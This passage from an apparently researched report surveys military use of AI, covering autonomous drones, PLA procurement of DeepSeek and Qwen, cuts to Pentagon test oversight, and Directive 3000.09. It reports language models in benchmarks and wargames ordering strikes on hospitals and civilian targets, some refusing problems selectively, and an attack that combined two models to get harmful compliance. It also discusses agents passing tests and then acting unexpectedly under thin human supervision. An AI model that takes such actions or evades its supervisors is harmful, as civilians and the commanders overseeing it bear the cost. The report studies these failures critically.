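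The chip can't show whether a foundation model was on board, because a version of the same computer runs OpenFlyV2, the academic model that found landmarks in a Shanghai park. The drone's code would be better evidence. Investigators described software that Russia had trained to recognize particular kinds of target, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) calls it object-recognition software. Both descriptions fit a narrow vision model. File sizes would help confirm this, since narrow detectors usually have tens of millions of parameters at most, far fewer than the vision-language model inside OpenFlyV2.

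As far as the evidence goes, the drone stayed within its programmers' limits and attacked the kind of object they had chosen, in a city where civilians were likely to be nearby. In October 2025, DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* reported that weak onboard computers kept fully autonomous drones "well out of reach". A drone that can handle a whole mission as well as a good pilot is still out of reach, but a force that accepts many mistakes can do without the pilot much sooner.

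Other reports of drones choosing their own targets are less well supported. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim that ten Ukrainian drones switched to a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, cut their links and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. A more reliable account comes from Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who described tests in occupied Crimea in which Ukrainian systems also select targets independently. Ukraine also reportedly planned to send about 1,000 drones a night against Moscow's airports, using software that compares the camera's view with stored aerial maps, but had not done so by late August 2026.

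The table grades the main cases separately for autonomy and for the type of model.

| Case | Evidence that software chose the target | Evidence of a language or vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian Molniya drones, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Strong: no antennas or radio signals, and readable code | None; the code points to a narrow model |
| Russian V2U drone | Moderate: CSIS says it comes closest to full autonomy | None reported |
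| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Moderate: a former minister described them | None reported |
| "Terminator mode", Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Weak: one developer's account | None reported |
| Russian Lancet drone | Weak: the manufacturer's claim | None reported |
| Helsing HX-2 | Software proposes a target and the pilot confirms it | None reported |
| The Fourth Law's guidance modules | None: the pilot chooses | None; the founder says the AI is very different |

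A secret trial could have escaped notice, especially on the Ukrainian side, where developers encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it. Russia is less likely to keep one secret for long if it continues to use drones with unencrypted computers, which Ukrainians can recover and examine.

*Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article, describes small groups of Ukrainian drones that coordinate after one pilot sets the target. But in January 2026 Azhnyuk called the state of swarming "overstated", even though his company, The Fourth Law, sells drone autonomy. Neither account mentions a language model.

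### Software that reads intercepts and chats

Language software has a clearer role on the ground. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian system Griselda processes intercepted Russian calls and the thousands of messages that Ukrainian soldiers post in group chats. It transcribes the calls, picks out names, places and equipment, and links related reports. The results appear on the map in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software.

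It is unclear whether Griselda uses a large language model. CSIS mentions techniques such as recognizing names and sorting texts by topic, which are older than ChatGPT, and names no model. Griselda's founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimates that it cuts human labor by 99%, but CSIS gives no error rate.

The check on Griselda's output is better than most. If the software reports Russian vehicles in a village, a nearby drone crew can fly there and look. This gives the crew information that the software didn't have. The officers who approved the strike in Minab seem to have lacked such information. The check works well for claims about what is at a location, as long as the vehicles haven't moved and aren't decoys. It helps much less with claims about what a Russian commander intends, and it doesn't help with messages that the software wrongly discarded.

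## Procurement notices, patents and research papers from China and other countries

Ukrainian investigators could read the code on Russia's drones because the drones came down in Ukraine. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish no test scores for language models. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on documents, which are plentiful because PLA units advertise online for suppliers and military researchers publish papers and file patents.

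A patent shows that somebody had an idea. A tender, a public request for bids, shows that a unit wanted something and probably had a budget for it. A contract award shows a purchase, and a research paper can show that a prototype existed, if the researchers ran it. Even all four together don't show that soldiers use a system or that it works.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are under the PLA, described a military chatbot called ChatBIT in June 2024, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta had let anyone download, according to RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025). They then trained it further on 100,000 military conversations, according to The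 Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 6.5 gigabytes, so an army that can't send its documents to an American company could run it on a good desktop computer with no outside connection.

The ChatBIT paper is good evidence only of a prototype. According to Reuters, the researchers rated ChatBIT above some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured capability or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service. RSIS describes it as a model designed to support military operations, but The Decoder notes that the paper doesn't specify the exact applications.

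Meta said military use broke Llama's terms, but it had little control over copies people had already downloaded. Days later, it allowed the American military to use Llama.

### What the tenders ask for

By 2025 the PLA's buyers had moved on to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (carried in Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, by Cheung and Lau (2025) of the Jamestown Foundation, counts dozens of such documents over six months. The PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so DeepSeek appears in a tiny fraction of the PLA's public purchasing, and secret purchases aren't listed.

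The largest published study, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. These included requests for robots, data storage and virtual reality, and the researchers deliberately didn't count them by technique, so the figure is not a count of foundation models. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. CSET concluded that many were probably trials, and that the PLA may not expect much from each one. It also warned that the requests don't show whether the PLA adopted anything, or how well any system performed.

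The notices are no longer online, and CSET did not cite them individually because of their sensitivity, so other researchers can't easily check its quotations.

More recent notices name the models. The table combines examples from a blog post by two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick (*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*), and from IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by two US House committees.

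| Date of notice | What the PLA asked for | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, which staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A range for practicing cyberattacks | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, question answering, drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
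| No date given | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Building software and agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

The PLA wants foundation models for much the same jobs as the Pentagon does. The request for vehicle control sounds like the orchestrators in the American contest, though neither the bidders nor the outcome is public. "DeepSeek-70B" is presumably the version that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, in which case American open models were still involved a year after ChatBIT.

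Counting notices can overstate the number of projects. The March 2025 notice for a cyber range listed "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements, and so did another dated July 10, which IANS describes. The notices may be for two ranges, or the army may have been trying again to buy the first one.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" these models, but requests for bids can't prove that. They also say, more safely, that the documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. They wrote to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The House committees, whose Republican chairmen also want restrictions on Chinese AI, did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They may know more than they have said, because the contents page published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists a classified annex to their report.

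The evidence of purchases is somewhat firmer. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust. The company's defense contracts are for AI hardware based mainly on Huawei chips and appear to be worth tens of millions of renminbi (a few million dollars). Buying servers of this kind shows that the PLA is serious about running AI models on its own premises, but the contracts don't show what staff do with them.

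Direct evidence of use is rare and fairly mundane. In 2025 a senior official at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters, said that the team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. Operational use has only been inferred. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and is "likely" using them for intelligence work. Those levels of confidence seem about right.

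### A vehicle, some patents and smaller models

In February 2025 the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it said was powered by DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support missions autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. The unveiling is evidence of a prototype, but DeepSeek's role in it is much less clear. If a language model took three seconds to respond, the vehicle would travel 42 meters in that time at that speed, so the model more likely interprets orders while other software does the driving. Norinco didn't answer Reuters' questions.

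Beihang University, known for military aviation research, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make better decisions against small, slow, low-flying targets. According to Recorded Future, a state-owned defense institute applied in December 2024 to patent a military language model trained on intercepts, satellite imagery and reports from human sources, to assist with every phase of intelligence work. Reuters cautioned that patents don't necessarily indicate working technology. It also couldn't establish whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives.

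Research papers show a little more about what Chinese military researchers have built. In August 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 papers and patents, many of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). They describe distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, to run entirely inside military networks. This is a real prototype in which one foundation model helps train another, although GPT-3.5 is very old by now. The arrangement protects secrets only if the code sent to GPT-3.5 contained no classified information.

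Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences used distillation to fit a target-recognition model onto tactical hardware, then ran it in simulated maritime operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. This is the closest thing to a field test in the Chinese material. But distillation also works on narrow models, so its use doesn't show that a foundation model was involved, and the description fits a narrow vision model better than a vision-language model.

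### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

Researchers at China's Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain, forces and other variables, in 48 seconds. They said a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify either figure.

These figures make the software 3,600 times faster, but the time given for human planners looks odd. To get through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours, a team would have to work without sleep and finish one every 17 seconds. Even ten planners splitting the work would have less than three minutes per scenario. In the American DASH experiments, crews took about 16 minutes to write three plans. Either the planners did something much simpler than assessing a battle, or the 48 hours is an estimate, not a measured time.

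The software spent about five milliseconds on each scenario. If DeepSeek had written a verdict of just 70 tokens for each one, it would have had to produce nearly 15,000 tokens a second. A large set of servers could do that, but a simpler explanation is that an ordinary simulation ran the scenarios while the language model set them up or summarized the results. In that case, most of the speed comes from the simulation, which is an older kind of software.

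The researchers' claim also includes no measure of the assessments' accuracy. Running more scenarios reduces sampling error. If two forces are evenly matched, 100 simulated battles estimate each side's chance of winning to within about ten percentage points, and 10,000 to within about one. But if the simulation assumes that a missile hits twice as often as it does, all 10,000 runs contain that mistake, and the result is precise but wrong. A better test would be to withhold the results of some past exercises, ask both the system and a team of planners to predict them, and publish how often each was right.

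### What Chinese military writers say about the limits

Some of the sharpest criticism of these systems comes from the PLA's research institutions, which Cheung and Lau surveyed. Supporters include the institute that designs Chengdu's fighters and groups linked to the National University of Defense Technology, but even they generally say that the PLA must confirm the advantages through its own verification and that oversight must preserve human authority.

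Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, too large for small autonomous vehicles. They describe V3 as more compact, but say it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. However, DeepSeek released both models at the same size, about 671 billion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, either would need about 335 gigabytes, more than five times the memory of Nvidia's AGX Orin module. The experts may have meant a smaller model derived from V3. Other Chinese researchers write that DeepSeek is one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

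Evaluators at defense research institutes also complained of fluctuating response times, results they couldn't reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests too small for statistical confidence. Western readers have the same complaints about published results of American systems.

Supporters of wide adoption recommend federated verification, watermarks and multifactor authentication. These can help establish who is using a model and whether someone has tampered with it, but they do little to prevent an untampered model from assigning the wrong target.

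Chinese defense leaders have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of weapons. It is hard to tell how much protection this gives, partly because the PLA, according to Probasco and colleagues, doesn't trust its officers' decision-making skills and sees AI as a way to compensate. If so, the officers who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes are the same people whose judgment it is meant to improve. A hesitant officer who knows that superiors trust the software more may well approve whatever it recommends. CSET warns that overreliance on such systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

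### France, Britain and India

France has been more open about its supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, which is also working with Helsing on vision-language-action models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, which are to run on French-controlled infrastructure. It definitely involves a foundation model, and the main stated restriction is on where the data goes. The announcement is evidence of a purchase, but it includes no measurements of how well the models do any military task.

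The British Army has gone further toward battlefield use with Asgard, a network that links sensors, targeting software and weapons. The Army tested a prototype in an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, which is evidence that soldiers have used a working system. But the government's public descriptions refer to AI in general, and much of what Asgard does, such as finding vehicles in images and matching them with weapons, doesn't require a language model.

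Most of the public evidence about India concerns intentions. Press reports in 2025 described army plans for many AI tools, including chatbots and text summarizers based on language models.

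## Official testing, audits and outside benchmarks

The Chinese tenders and patents don't show whether anything the PLA bought works. Before the US military can buy a major weapon in quantity, it must run an operational test, which Congress defined as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions", to find out whether typical military users can fight effectively with the equipment. Computer simulation alone doesn't satisfy the law, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in a war. Neither the companies' demonstrations nor the Air Force's DASH experiments, which took place in simulation, would qualify.

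Operational testing is done in addition to developmental testing. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains that developmental tests check whether a system meets its design requirements, while operational tests check whether it does what the military wants it for. For example, a drone could pass its developmental test by recognizing trucks at the specified distance, but fail its operational test because tired soldiers can't use it in the rain.

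The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an agency that runs operational tests. A small Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, known as DOT&E, oversees the tests of the most important programs and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, and the Senate must confirm its director, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Lawmakers acted after scandals, including one over rifles that jammed in Vietnam.

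These rules fit AI software poorly. The strictest duties apply to major acquisition programs, which Congress defines mainly by cost, and the military increasingly buys through faster routes. The route for rapid prototyping and fielding had about 110 projects in February 2026, and only 15 were on the test office's oversight list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) whether lawmakers need to explicitly require oversight of such projects. Pentagon directive 3000.09 sets separate testing rules for autonomous weapons, but a language model that helps staff rank targets isn't a weapon in that sense.

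### How far the Pentagon cut its test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff, with at most one senior executive among them (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The office had to end all contractor support within seven days and could request some of it again after 60 days. Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, became acting director.

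Published figures for the cut range from "more than 50%" to about three-quarters. The memorandum contains no percentage or starting number, so each figure depends on the starting number its source used.

| What the source counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, civilian and military (Military Times) | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilian staff (Military Times) | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Authorized civilian positions (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |

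The first two counts come from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), where an unnamed defense official gave the "more than 50%" figure. The gap between 82 and 126 probably reflects vacant posts, at least in part. The 76% figure best describes the cut to the office's intended capacity, and the 52% figure the cut to its actual staff. Neither includes the contractors, who probably account for much of the more than $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save. Divided among the 96 abolished positions alone, that saving would be over $3 million each.

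Hegseth justified the changes by citing an internal review that had found redundant work, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons. His argument has some merit, since GAO found that the changes did streamline some processes, and long formal tests suit software poorly when its makers release a new version every month. The Defense Science Board had also called for shifting from testing tied to each purchase to continuous testing. But continuous testing needs testers who join early and stay, so it is hard to see how it would work with only a quarter of the civilian posts left.

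Staff who remained after the cuts told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They pointed out that the oversight list had fallen from 265 programs to 173. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian position rose from about two to nearly six.

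GAO's evidence comes partly from interviews with employees who had just lost colleagues and presumably wanted them back. Its published summary names no weapon that reached troops with a defect because of the cut. However, such a defect might take years to surface, and the office that was cut is the one that would normally document it. According to the letter, as of May 2026 the Pentagon had not justified the reorganization or provided the analysis of its effects that Congress had required.

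### What official reviewers have published

The annual reports of the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, used to be the best public source on whether American weapons worked. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has 38 entries in its lists of department-wide and Army programs, including a tactical truck, a new rifle and the Army's pay system. The lists include neither Maven Smart System, the best-known AI system the American military has used in combat, nor Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new command software. Maven may be absent because it wasn't yet a program of record in the year the report covers. A classified assessment could also exist.

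The report does discuss AI in general. Quade wanted to build diagnostic tools into software, collect test data throughout a system's life and measure how much work and frustration the system causes users. DOT&E has written that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". That seems right, and it implies more work for testers. The office has urged the department to recruit and keep people with AI and software skills, while the office's own staff was shrinking.

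The public may not see the next report. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill describes objections to the removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reports in *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026) that readers now need a special access card, and that the stated concern was that adversaries could use AI to analyze the reports.

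That concern is plausible, because a model can collect scattered remarks about weak points from decades of reports much faster than a person can. But any serious adversary has had years to download the old reports, and the watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies back online, so the change will matter most for future reports. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and Warren and Norcross argue that Congress meant the public to have it too.

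GAO also reviewed the Pentagon's testing rules and made 13 recommendations in December 2025, including involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and regularly asking users for their views. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, the department had not carried out any of the recommendations by August 2026.

In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer rated an early prototype of its new command software, Next Generation Command and Control, "very high risk" in an internal security memo, which Breaking Defense and Reuters reported the next month. A team led by Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft was building the system. According to the memo, the Army could not control which users saw which data, see what those users did, or verify that the software was secure. One outside application had 25 serious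 flaws in its code.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot of the program, and Palantir said that reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer said that the process had helped the service find and reduce the risks. These replies are compatible with the memo, because it described an early version and some of the worst flaws were in other companies' applications. The review covered security, not the quality of any foundation model's answers. But the missing record of user activity would matter a great deal for a language model, because investigators need to know what an officer asked and what the model answered.

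The Pentagon has published more about how to test language models than about test results. In February 2024, DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, had hired Scale AI to develop methods for testing them. By the end of that year, Scale AI was selling the government a language model, Defense Llama, so it had helped design tests for the kind of product it sold. The CDAO also published a toolkit to help project teams identify the risks of generative AI.

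The office did release results from one red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarizing medical notes and answering medical questions. In January 2025 the Pentagon announced that they had reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Red-teaming is a good way to discover kinds of failure, but the total isn't an error rate, and that many people looking for faults would find some in almost any system. The office has not announced a similar exercise with targeting staff, which would be more relevant to combat.

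### How an agent can pass a test and still surprise its users

More testers would help with ordinary software, but Richard and colleagues argue that agents pose a deeper problem because they break assumptions that the usual testing methods depend on. They reviewed 26 documents, mostly from Western military organizations, extracted 240 separate testing practices, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on.

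| What established tests assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behavior into groups and try one case from each | It makes up new plans, and two that look alike may differ greatly |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to search |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | It can gain tools and helper agents after the test |
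| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Results stay valid until somebody changes the software | Its memory can change its behavior without an update |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Its parts exchange free text that nobody specified beforehand |
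| A person can follow the system and step in | It may work too fast, or on too many things at once |

According to Richard and colleagues, testers with clear requirements and good data can still draw the wrong conclusion, because behavior in the test may not predict behavior in the field.

One of their examples is an agent that manages forces across a theater. It tracks which units are ready, checks logistics and reporting systems for updates, and proposes new tasks for units unprompted. A commander approves or rejects each proposal.

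Testers can't try every proposal, so they sort the proposals into groups that should behave alike and test one from each. Moving a unit from one task to another looks like a natural group, so the testers pick a case in which the agent moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. The proposal is sensible, the agent passes, and the testers record that it handles reassignments.

Later, in the field, an hour before the main attack, the agent proposes reassigning the unit that is screening it. The attacking force would lose its protection when it is most vulnerable. The test's designers saw this as another reassignment, so the earlier pass appears to cover it.

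Even if the testers added a separate group for units that protect an attack, the agent might still reassign the fuel trucks that the screening unit depends on, which looks like a harmless support move. Each new group covers only dangers someone has already thought of. A hypothetical theater with 40 units and 12 possible tasks has 480 single reassignments and about 110 million sequences of three (480³). Most are harmless, and whether one is dangerous depends on timing and on what other units are doing.

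The commander might not catch the mistake, because the agent determines how many proposals there are, and busy periods leave the least time to check each one. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable and also when officers stop looking closely, so a high approval rate is poor evidence that supervision works. They suggest recording how often officers reject proposals, and why.

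They still see a use for testing, and derive ten narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature. Several would help in this case. The military could approve the agent only for support units in a defined area, so that nobody relies on it for combat units. Ordinary code could block any move of a unit assigned to protect an attack, much as DroneServer's geofence blocked forbidden flights whatever the language model requested. Testers could examine the whole chain of searches and decisions, because a good final proposal may rest on a bad step. They could also give the agent the same situation many times and report how much its proposals vary.

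Even the coded rule depends on accurate data. If a record wrongly lists the screening unit as in reserve, the code will allow the move. The rule therefore protects against the agent's bad judgment but not against outdated entries like the one that apparently led to the strike in Minab.

Some evidence can come only from use in the field. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the tested agent and occasionally give it the same live inputs as the fielded agent. If their answers start to differ, the fielded agent's memory has probably changed its behavior, and the old test results may no longer apply. Richard and colleagues also want evidence to expire after a set time or event, and a named person to be responsible for the remaining risk.

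The problem also affects counts of flawless runs. About 300 flawless runs would rule out a failure rate above 1%, but only if the runs are independent and the system doesn't change between them. An agent that remembers earlier runs may meet neither condition.

One objection is that human staff officers also vary, remember and reinterpret their orders, and armies don't test them exhaustively. Armies limit a junior officer's authority, supervise closely and widen the limits with experience. The narrower claims amount to something similar for agents. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a flaw in a widely used model can appear in every headquarters on the same day, whereas an officer's bad habit affects only one.

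The study has limits. Richard and colleagues drew their conclusions from reasoning about documents and tested no agent. They also conducted a dozen interviews with experts they found through personal contacts. Classified programs may already have solved some of the problems, and many of the proposed remedies come from papers and have not been tried in a command post. The study also leaves the assumption about human supervision largely unexamined, because assessing it would take experiments with people.

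### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH*, an academic benchmark (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested the models on 136 battlefield problems drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model had to write a plan of action. Three AI models then graded the plans using checklists that military lawyers had prepared from international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war.

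Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the nine models, with plans that met the legal requirements in 92.0% of the cases where the law constrained them. The three leading commercial models all scored at least 85%, and three large open models scored between about 76% and 82%. Three small models of the kind that might fit on a portable device scored 31.0% to 38.5%. The larger models mostly made subtle errors, such as misjudging whether the harm to civilians was excessive. The small models often ordered strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are legally protected.

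Models that refused more problems did not always show better legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the problems and Claude refused 8.1%, but Claude was more legally compliant. All the commercial models refused problems drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, though the violence was similar.

The tests with missing or contradictory information are the most useful for judging how models would perform in unscripted conditions. When Li and colleagues deleted 40% of the sentences in the problems, Claude's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 out of 1. When they deleted 60%, it fell to 0.52. Contradictory reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when they affected 40% of the information. Models tended to choose one version of events and ignore the conflict, or to fall back on simple methods such as counting troops. They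 did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification, as a good staff officer would.

Compressing the small models to 4 bits per parameter made them much worse. Llama-3.2-3B's legal score, for example, fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. This kind of compression usually reduces a model's performance only slightly, so the result would be worth replicating. The compressed models still averaged 17 to 20 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, compared with a target of five. Asking models to reason before answering raised legal scores by 3.8 percentage points on average.

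There is some reason to doubt the grading, because each of the three AI judges was also being tested and helped to grade its own plans. Li and colleagues checked the method against human experts on 27 problems. The five models they tried as judges agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklists and 71.1% without them. A judge that errs one time in nine can't reliably separate a score of 92% from one of 88.5%, though it can easily separate either from 31%. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

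### Red Lines and Grey Zones

Drinkall studied what models choose when they are not asked about the law. The study ran 90 simulations of an air crisis, 30 for each of three models, divided evenly between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations over 14 turns. Each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes. The menu included five clearly civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five with both civilian and military uses, such as a port.

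Every model struck civilian targets in some simulations. The number of runs with such strikes ranged from 5 of 30 to 20 of 30, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini was large enough to rule out chance with much confidence. A simulation allows up to 252 actions, so civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of the actions available to Llama. That rate is still serious, because an army that deliberately bombed a hospital once in 70 decisions would be committing war crimes repeatedly.

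The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll, based on the average of three real attacks, so a railway station counted as 30 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These values allow a comparison between models but don't predict real casualties. The region made no detectable difference to the number of strikes on civilian targets.

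The main weakness is the list of options given to the models, which openly included a strike on a refugee camp. No sensible targeting system would offer that. A model playing a fictional nation may also respond as if the exercise were a game. The three models are old, and newer ones may behave better, though Drinkall's method would make that easy to check.

### Why the benchmarks can't replace field tests

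Both benchmarks test a model by itself. A fielded system also has instructions from its developers, databases, search tools, coded limits and people who approve its output. These additions can make the system safer or more dangerous than the model alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests, while an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time.

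The benchmarks also give the model a description of the target. Drinkall's menu labels the hospital as a hospital, but the target record in Minab apparently didn't identify the school as a school, so a model with perfect legal judgment might have approved the same strike. WARBENCH comes closer to this situation because it includes missing and contradictory reports, but it doesn't test whether a model that could order a new satellite image would do so unprompted.

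A bad score is still informative, because an army has little reason to put a model that overlooks hospitals into a targeting system. The tests are also cheap enough to run on every new version. A good score only justifies a more realistic trial. For example, evaluators could give the complete system and its usual staff a list of several hundred targets that includes 20 outdated or false records, and count how many of the 20 the staff approve. They could then repeat the exercise without the model to see whether it had helped.

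## Rules and contract terms that limit the models

No armed force has published a trial of that kind. For now, the Pentagon and its suppliers guard against a model's mistakes mainly by restricting what people may use it for. The Pentagon does this through its policy on autonomous weapons, and suppliers do it mostly through contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions on Claude. The lawsuits that followed put emails and internal memos on the public record, so outsiders probably know more about the limits on Claude than about those on any other military language model.

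### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), officials described its most recent revision, in January 2023, as a clarification. Under the directive, the people who order or carry out an attack must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to it. The directive doesn't set a fixed level. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react, while a drone searching for trucks on a road usually leaves more time. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision as a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

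US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 mainly adds a review procedure for autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it, unless it qualifies for one of several exemptions. The directive also requires testing, and people must be able to step in if the weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules.

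The review doesn't cover early research. It also doesn't cover cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Officials can waive the review. Congress addressed the notification of waivers in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

The public can read the directive but can't see how the Pentagon applies it. A spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a given drone passed the review, failed it or never needed one.

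### What the directive requires of a model that only recommends

A language model that ranks targets for an officer doesn't trigger the senior review, because the officer selects the target. The weapon the officer fires may not trigger it either. The Tomahawk cruise missiles that apparently hit the school in Minab fly to a location that people chose beforehand, so the directive would not class them as autonomous, whatever software had put the school on the target list.

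The review isn't required whether an officer studies one recommendation for an hour or approves 80 in that time, a rate one Maven user described, because the weapon doesn't select its own target in either case. The commander is still supposed to exercise appropriate judgment, but the definition doesn't set a minimum time per target or require consulting a second source.

An orchestrator is harder to classify because the same software could need a senior review for one mission and not for another. If a commander approves a strike on one truck and the software picks the drone, a person has still selected the target. But if the commander approves a mission to destroy any launchers in a valley, and the software later finds three and assigns a drone to each, the system has arguably selected and engaged the targets without further human intervention.

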